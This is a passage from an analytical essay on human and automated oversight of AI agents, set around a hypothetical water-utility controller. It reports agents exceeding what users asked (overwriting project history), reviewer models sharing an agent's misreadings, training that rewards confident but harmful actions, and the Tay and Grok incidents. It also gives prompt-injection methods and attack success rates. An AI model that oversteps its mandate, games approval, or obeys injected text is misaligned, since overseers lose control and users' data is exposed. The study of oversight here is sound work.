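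Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many had little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder to follow. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

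### Checking the work afterwards

Reviewing a finished task instead of every step means fewer interruptions, but it leaves the reviewer with a long record to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

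In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct figure.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the checklist, against six and a half with the other two. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked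 sensible, and a flowchart makes a process look sensible even when one of its steps went wrong.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a new one that built the checklist into the full record. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, too small a difference to mean much with 12 participants. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The new display might shorten a queue a little, but a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

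### Reviewing a sample

If people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose the water operators review 1% of all commands, or 18 an hour. If a fault affects k commands, and a reviewer recognises a faulty command with probability d, the chance that the sample exposes the fault is:

1 − (1 − 0.01d)^k

With perfect reviewers (d = 1), a single bad command has a 1% chance of being found. A fault that affects 100 commands has a 63% chance, and one that affects 300 has a 95% chance. If the operators recognised bad commands only as often as Anthropic's testers did, a fault would have to affect about 2,200 commands to reach 95%.

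Sampling is therefore good at finding errors that a system makes repeatedly, but nearly useless against a rare disaster. It also provides weaker evidence of overall safety than people might expect. If operators review 300 random commands perfectly and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, which would still allow up to 18 bad commands an hour. At 4 minutes each, those reviews would occupy all three operators for almost seven hours. By then the controller may have updated its weights, so the results would apply to a version that is no longer running.

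The reviewers need testing too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This gives the utility an estimate of d, and the chance of finding a planted error may help keep reviewers engaged.

### Ranking by risk

A more efficient approach is to spend people's time on the actions most likely to do harm. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with changes to its software. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the number of lines per change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

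Meta's system, RADAR, scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Low-scoring changes can take effect without a person reading them, after automated checks and a review by a language model. Riskier changes go to people. To qualify for this process, a source of automated changes must have 60 days without incidents and few reversals. Each source also has a daily limit. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

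Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the software reviews better than people do. RADAR picks the easy cases, so the comparison would look favourable even if its reviews added nothing.

This approach depends heavily on how well the score predicts incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, so it makes sense for people to focus on the flagged changes. But the other 40% of harmful changes are not flagged, and people may never review them. A score that learns from past incidents may also do badly on new kinds of fault, which are common in a storm.

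Besanson argues that organisations should decide the rule for calling a person and the number of staff together. Setting the threshold by the number of reviewers available, though tempting, would leave risky commands unreviewed. In the storm, three water operators at a load of 0.8 could handle only the top fifth of the flagged commands, and the other 144 an hour would be just as risky as before. If the risk requires more reviews than the staff can do, organisations should hire more people or block some kinds of action outright, and irreversible actions are an obvious place to start.

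### Approving in batches

One decision can also cover many actions. If the operators could review 15 similar valve commands together in 10 minutes, they would clear 270 an hour and keep up with the storm. But each mistaken approval would release 15 bad commands.

Whether blanket approval is safe depends on how precisely it specifies what happens next. Meta allows it for automated edits that follow an exact rule, such as replacing one function name with another throughout its code. Someone checks the rule once, and every edit follows from it. When a language model writes the edits, each one may differ, so RADAR checks them individually. Similarly, an operator could safely approve a fixed pumping schedule for the next hour, but approving "keep the pressure normal" would leave nearly every decision to the controller.

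Users of coding agents often approve too broadly. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands as of June 2026, and nearly all of those permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. An agent's plan can also mislead users. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

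### Handing review to another model

In the newest approach, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. This became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI offers a similar mode, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex.

People still decide the policy. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users can specify which services and storage the agent may trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. Actions that only read data run without review, as do edits inside the project, which users can check and reverse later. The reviewing model judges the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't sway it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and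 a person takes over. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, the second model likewise replaces the person who answers requests but does not expand the agent's permissions.

Having a second model review the agent's actions nearly eliminates the queue of decisions waiting for a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The second model approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

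The reviewing model blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The model did as well late in a session as early on. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in their work. These results suggest that the model reviews requests better than a tired person clicking through them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review doesn't guarantee security.

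A reviewing model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 actions and the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions. If the errors are independent, about one action in 9,000 is dangerous and gets approved. If instead the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind the agent's action in half of the dangerous cases, it approves all of those and still misses 11% of the rest. About one action in 1,800 is then dangerous and gets approved, five times as many.

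Some evidence suggests that an AI reviewer can share the errors of the agent it checks. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as permission for it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The agent had interpreted the requests too broadly in the same way, and both models were versions of Claude.

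Having a person check what the reviewing model lets through may not help much if that person is equally fatigued. In the experiment with planted commands, human testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the model missed. That is about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, which suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to spot.

Besanson would not use a language model for these checks, because it is slow and has the same unpredictability that the checks are supposed to control. Fixed rules on amounts, identities and permitted ranges run in milliseconds and give the same answer every time. They suit a water controller that acts every 2 seconds, but they cannot judge whether a programmer's vague request covers a particular deletion. A utility could use rules to check every command and a model to check the 2% that the rules flag.

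Using a reviewing model from a different developer might reduce the errors of judgement that both models make, but not the errors that come from using the same data. A reviewing model needs a separate sensor to catch a false reading, as an automatic pressure limit does.

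## Attention and skill: what watching automation does to the person

The calculations so far use fixed values for an operator's chance of spotting a fault and the time they need to deal with it, but both depend on what the operator has been doing over the past hour and the past few years. Someone who mostly watches a controller run the pumps gets little practice at running them, and may have only a vague picture of the network when the controller fails.

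### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make its operators more important but less able to do their job. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who have to watch for failures and take over when something unusual happens. Those cases are often the hardest, and the machine now does the routine work that used to prepare operators for them.

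Suppose the water utility employs 12 operators and has 60 pressure faults a year. Before the controller was introduced, each operator handled about five faults a year. If the controller now handles 57 of them and leaves the three hardest, each operator handles about one every four years.

According to Bainbridge, three things suffer when people monitor automation, the first of which is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Without practice, people lose their feel for the timing and strength of a correction. Both matter a great deal when information arrives late, because delay leaves little room for misjudgement. An operator who is out of practice may set off oscillations and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the corrections caused them.

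Operators also lose knowledge of how the plant behaves. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process responds by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

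Finally, operators lose track of the plant's current state. Someone in control needs time to build up predictions and half-made decisions about the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a fault grew quickly, the water operators would have to act long before they had that feel.

Watching an automated system for failures is hard. When a utility installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, people can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually failed over the Pacific. The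 autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot gave out. The jet fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies and contains no new experiment. It applies best to systems that people can't simply switch off. Bainbridge accepts that a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is cheap and simple. A water network, by contrast, has to keep running, so someone must be able to operate it.

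### Why passive watching slows decisions

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. A water operator might see a low pressure reading in one district, realise that the sensor there has failed, and foresee that the controller will soon burst a pipe. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) treats the loss of any of these as being "out of the loop". By this definition, an operator who sees every reading but doesn't understand what the readings mean is out of the loop.

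Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. Some participants kept more control than others. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

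Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and think about where each one leads, but someone watching a program choose can follow along without doing either, just as a passenger can see the same streets as the driver without learning the way.

If passive watching doubled the water operators' decision time from 120 to 240 seconds, the controller would take 60 more actions before it stopped. That figure is only an illustration, since a navigation task can't be used to estimate how much passive watching would slow operators in a control room.

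In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley lists poor monitoring and changes in the feedback people get from the system as two other causes. Designers can restore missing feedback with a better display, but people may still look at it passively.

The talk uses a crash near Cali, Colombia, as an example. The experienced crew of a Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, and entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course while still descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was. Their computer showed the horizontal route clearly but not the terrain below. Poor awareness made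 the first error hard to spot, and puzzling over the computer then distracted the crew from a more urgent danger.

### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't maintain attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The water controller issues 900 commands in that time. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

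Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler with pilots preparing to land in a simulator. At set times, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters instead of using the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

Complacency is a different problem, in which people check a system too little because they trust it too much. In the classic experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people without pilot training a simulated flight with three tasks: steering, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. When participants monitored the engines by hand, they caught over 70% of failures. When automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel, they caught far fewer of the failures it missed. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their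 only task.

That last result suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. Other tasks draw it away from automation that seems to need no help. A utility that gives its operators more duties because a controller is reliable could therefore make them worse at supervising that controller. People with only one task can also lose focus, as the pilots did when their minds wandered.

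Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People may also take a machine's silence as a sign that all is well. In 1987, an airliner crashed on take-off from Detroit with its wing flaps and slats in the wrong position, killing all but one person on board. Kaber and Endsley explain that the crew relied on an automatic warning, which failed, and did not check the settings by hand.

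AI agents can mislead people in the same way. The people who missed the guessed price in the aquarium-pass task had the evidence in front of them, but it came with a finished answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before making their own.

Accident records suggest that these problems matter outside the laboratory, but the records are harder to interpret than experiments. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to NASA in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Investigators who already suspect over-reliance may be more inclined to conclude that the operator was inattentive too. Such reports also don't count the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

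### Does AI make people lose skills?

Mitchell and colleagues review the early evidence on AI, which covers several effects:

- Experts can lose skills they once had. The review cites studies that link sustained AI use to weaker analytical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities.
- Beginners may never gain the skills in the first place, because the AI does the work they would have learned from.
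- Skilled people may not use the skills they have. Users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Only the first is skill loss in the strict sense. A developer who skims an agent's code today might still find the bug if the agent were switched off tomorrow. But the difference may not matter much in the first few minutes of a failure in the water network.

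Much of the evidence is also indirect. One study the review cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may mean only that people do less mental work when a machine does some of it. It doesn't show that they would write worse without help a year later. Evidence about overseeing coding agents often comes from developers' own accounts, such as complaints that the work is "stultifying". These accounts are good evidence that developers are bored, but weak evidence that they have lost skill.

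A stronger test would measure how well people work without AI, both before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Without the comparison group, a harder mix of cases or a change of staff could look like a loss of skill.

### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. Older research on automation makes this plausible, but they present no new experiment that follows agents' supervisors over time.

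They also describe how poor oversight can change the AI itself. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Users then have less reason to look closely, so they approve even more carelessly.

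Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 whenever a person approves its action, and reviewers approve every safe action but catch a share d of harmful ones. Safe actions then receive an average reward of 1 and harmful ones 1 − d. The gap is d, so the less reviewers catch, the less training discourages harm. The gap is only 0.136 at the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment on planted commands, and about 0.05 at the rate of about 5% late in a session.

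Harmful actions can even earn more reward than safe ones. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of safe actions because the agent mentions its doubts, but catch only 5% of harmful actions that it describes with confidence. Safe actions then earn 0.90 on average and harmful ones 0.95, so training would favour the harmful ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training uses approval as a stand-in for good work.

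In a system that learns continually, the cycle could be fast. If the water controller used operators' approvals as training data, approvals from tired operators on the night shift could affect the version that runs the network in the morning.

Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call this feedback loop "potential". They cite evidence for some of its steps, including research in which users preferred models that agreed with them too readily, but they don't show the whole loop happening in a deployed agent. Its strength would depend on how much weight developers give approvals compared with other measures of success, such as whether the pressure stayed within safe limits.

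The paper answers three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise and track as a plan unfolds. It adds that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point identifies a real difference in workload, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, which could be a sign of adaptation.

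Better explanations and records would only partly solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but point out that people need attention to use them and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found misplaced confidence with their new display, which supports this caution. A display also can't make up for a shift that is too long.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper responds that this depends on future advances, and that training on people's preferences can't solve the problem if those people are inattentive. It adds that developers are moving towards feedback from AI, which makes human correction weaker still. But that move also weakens the feedback loop the paper describes, because careless human approvals matter less if training uses fewer of them.

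### Does more automation always make recovery harder?

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. If this always holds, every improvement to the water controller makes its rare failures harder to handle.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from an experiment in which Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. The levels differed in who monitored the boxes, devised a strategy, chose an option and carried it out. Six of them show the pattern:

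| Level | Monitors | Devises options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

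Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked what was happening and what would happen next.

In normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise the strategy. They missed the most boxes under manual control. In the talk from 2000, Endsley also reports that, across the ten levels, people took longest to recover from failures when the system let them queue tasks in advance. Perhaps they looked away while the computer worked through the queue. This result suggests that a particular feature can matter as much as the overall amount of automation.

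Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms for complex processes, doubt that general models of this kind are very useful. In a response to Kaber, they report that such models were poor at predicting how well people performed in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They would rather build prototypes and test them in realistic conditions. Their objection is reasonable, because experiments with students and moving boxes are a poor substitute for trained operators running a plant. But they supported the claim about prediction by citing a paper they were still preparing, and even if the models do predict poorly, that doesn't show that automation is harmless.

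Older studies also suggest that automation does not always harm human performance. Bainbridge cites one in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning less in abnormal weather but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them to think. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation and that their results were mixed.

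The safer conclusion is that automation often makes recovery harder, and how much harder depends on the design and the task. To find out, a utility would have to stage failures in a realistic simulator and time how long its own operators take to recover, because a scale of automation levels can't provide that answer.

### Keeping overseers able to intervene

If passive watching is the problem, one remedy is to give people part of the work to do. Kaber and Endsley's results favour having people make the plan and the computer carry it out. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber later applied similar reasoning to cars, arguing that drivers of conditionally automated vehicles should do more of the navigation and monitoring.

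The water operators can't choose 43,200 commands a day, but they could set target pressures and tank levels once an hour and leave the valves to the controller. They would then have to think about demand and the weather, and could compare what happens with what they expected. However, their plans may be worse than the controller's. The experiments lasted only minutes, so they can't show whether this arrangement preserves skill over years.

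A related method is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, but note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. If an organisation makes this step optional, few people may do it.

Planted errors measure how many faults reviewers catch, and they can also show when a reviewer needs relief. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The tests may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence for this is indirect. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common.

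But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. They could also come to assume that every fault is a test. If the utility planted 100 errors for each real one, an operator who assumed that an error was fake would be right 99% of the time. Telling operators straight away when they have caught a test would limit the damage to trust. Test errors must never reach a real pump. Managers should also be careful about using the scores to judge staff. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

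Changing operators every half hour would keep each watch within the limit on vigilance, but each new operator needs time to understand what the plant is doing. If operators arrived 15 minutes early to catch up, each half-hour watch would take 45 minutes of staff time. If they needed 30 minutes, it would take an hour.

Switching one person between manual and automatic control avoids the handover. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis with 30 participants, varied the share of time they spent under automation. That share had little effect on situation awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, but it did change how heavy the workload felt. So switching may help manage fatigue without doing much for awareness. The thesis measured performance on a short simulated task, so it doesn't show whether regular manual work preserves skill.

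**Practice without the system.** Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their long-term skills by taking manual control for a short period in every shift. A water operator who ran one quiet district by hand for half an hour on 200 shifts a year would get 100 hours of practice. That seems better preparation than one real fault every four years, although quiet periods don't teach people how to handle emergencies.

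Simulators can fill part of that gap. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basics of how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they should teach general strategies for diagnosing problems as well as responses to particular faults.

The water controller makes this harder because it changes every few hours. Practice on the pumps stays useful, since pipes and valves behave much as they did last month, but an operator who has learned to recognise an old version of the controller's mistakes may be slow to notice a new version's mistakes. The simulator would need to run the current version, and someone would have to tell the operators when the controller's behaviour had changed.

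## Live sensors and the internet: who and what steers the system

Trainers choose the data that the controller receives in a simulator. Once in service, the controller acts on live input, which is data that arrives from sensors, users or the internet while the system runs. The utility still sets the goals and limits, but the live input determines which permitted actions the controller takes. Anyone who can change a pressure reading can therefore change how the pumps run, without altering the controller or asking an operator.

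Live input can mislead the controller because a sensor is wrong, because an outsider wrote the content it reads, or because the controller's own earlier actions shaped the data. In each case the software may be working as designed, so an operator who looks for a bug may not find one.

### Sensors that mislead

A utility with 5,000 sensors would have 500 failures a year, more than one a day, if each sensor failed once in ten years on average. Operators can easily spot a dead sensor, but one that freezes at a plausible value or drifts slightly every week is much harder to catch because each reading looks normal.

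A common remedy is to install three sensors and use the middle reading. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. But three sensors in the same underground chamber can all fail in the same flood. If floods and other shared causes made all three wrong 0.1% of the time, they would cause most of the remaining errors.

Physics provides another check. If meters show 100 litres a second entering a tank and 80 leaving, the tank should gain 72 cubic metres an hour. If the level gauge shows no rise, either an instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. The check doesn't identify which, but it gives an operator a reason to look. It also makes deception harder, because anyone faking the level reading would have to fake the flow readings too.

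Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, point out that a sticker can fool a computer vision system, but that physical signals are still hard to fake. Fooling radar, for example, took stealth aircraft or jamming. Text is easy to fake, since anyone can type that a reservoir is contaminated.

### The hacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. They had apparently prepared by phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or access. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports phishing attempts on AP's corporate network before the attack.

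The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 143 points, or about 1%, and recovered within five minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare* (2013). *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* puts the temporary loss for S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. Oil prices and US government bond yields also moved.

By then, trading programs could already analyze news. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, describes commercial services that gave each word in a story a positive or negative score so programs could trade on the total. But these programs probably didn't start the fall. The tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m., and the first high-frequency trading firms reacted about 15 seconds later, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, concluded that people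 made the first trades and that programs joined in once prices were falling. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume then disappeared in 20 seconds. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* is more cautious than Hunsader, because events moved so fast and firms keep their algorithms secret.

If Hunsader is right, the hackers could influence a program that never read the tweet, as long as it read prices that other people had moved. Blocking Twitter would not have protected such a program, just as removing the news feed would not protect the water controller if a false rumour made thousands of people fill their baths.

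The false story never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. A rule requiring confirmation on the wire would have stopped a program from trading on the tweet itself, but would also have made it slower than its rivals whenever the news was true. AP issued a correction at 1:12 p.m. (Associated Press, 2013). Prices recovered, but anyone who had sold near the bottom still lost money.

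### Chatbots that follow their audience

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours of contact with Twitter users, it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without any lasting change to the system. The remarks Tay produced itself might have come from something it had stored, but Microsoft's statement doesn't establish whether they did.

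Microsoft already had a chatbot called Xiaoice, which had talked with 15 million people in China. Xiaoice's record depended on its users as well as its software, and Tay met different users. Similarly, testing a water controller on ten years of ordinary weather reports wouldn't show how it would respond to reports written to deceive it.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", although its weights had not changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and not to be afraid to offend. As a result, Grok followed the lead of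 earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, instead of refusing or answering responsibly. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI said the update was "independent of the underlying language model".

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to the text that Willison (2025) reproduces, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and had to run experiments to find out which lines caused them. The lines were short and in plain English, but their effect depended on what users had written above them, so reading the instructions alone would not have revealed it.

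xAI's account explains replies in hostile threads better than it explains the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes made without prompting. The company had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The users probably steered Grok as far as they did because its operator had loosened the limits.

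### When text becomes an instruction

A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all arrive in that sequence, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts the model should obey and which it should only read. An AI agent may therefore follow instructions contained in a web page, including text that is invisible to people. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It could lead an agent to share a user's emails or drain a bank account (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic points out that when an agent browses the web, every page, advertisement and embedded document is a possible source of injected instructions.

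Most older software keeps commands separate from data. A word processor, for example, doesn't carry out the sentences that someone types into it. Language models are useful partly because they treat all text alike, but this also means they can follow instructions contained in their data. Schneier and Raghavan argue that this weakness comes from the models' design, so better filtering alone can't fix it.

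Schneier and Raghavan's essay uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a version of the perception-action loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot who completes the loop faster than an opponent acts on fresher information, but that advantage disappears if the opponent supplies the observations. An agent on the web has to read untrusted sources to be useful, which gives attackers a way in, and a faster loop leaves less time for checking. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure.

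The trade-off is plausible, but they don't prove it, and tests show large differences in security between agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models long computer tasks and planted hostile instructions in files, program output and other material. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. The models included small and older ones, but not the strongest ones of late 2026.

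Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on cases where attacks usually worked. Separate filter models reduced the success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Stricter written instructions to the agent reduced it to 14.3% but made some models worse at their intended tasks. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so operators who rely on an agent to report attacks may rarely learn of them.

Training helps too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model resisted prompt injections better than earlier OpenAI models in every evaluation. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

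The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes recurring public contests in which developers and government institutes test agents. In the late 2025 round, participants successfully attacked all 13 models they targeted, more than 8,000 times in total.

A persistent attacker can succeed even when each attempt has a low chance of working. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time against an attacker that adapts its methods. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has called firm guarantees against such attacks "challenging", according to The Decoder. Mick McNeil, head of the agent company Deliverance AI, says in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin,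 2026) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection."

It is therefore safer to assume that some injections will work and to limit what they can do. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, controls how information flows through an agent, so fixed rules can block an injection without relying on the model's judgement. The water utility could let a language model read the news but accept only one number from it, a demand forecast between 80% and 130% of normal. A malicious page could then distort the forecast but could not change the disinfectant dose.

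Two problems would remain. Even a perfect defence against injection would let through a false report that a football match has been cancelled, because the report contains no instruction. An agent with a memory may also store what it reads. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that a document from a routine web search can affect an unrelated session weeks later. Chu found no benchmark that tests for such delayed attacks.

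### When the system's own effects return as data

A system's predictions can also distort the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank's data then seem to confirm the prediction.

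When data drift away from what a model expects, developers usually retrain it. Each new version θₜ₊₁ is the one with the lowest average loss, or error score, on the data that arrived while version θₜ was in use. But a different version produces different data, so retraining can end up chasing a moving target. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the versions settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

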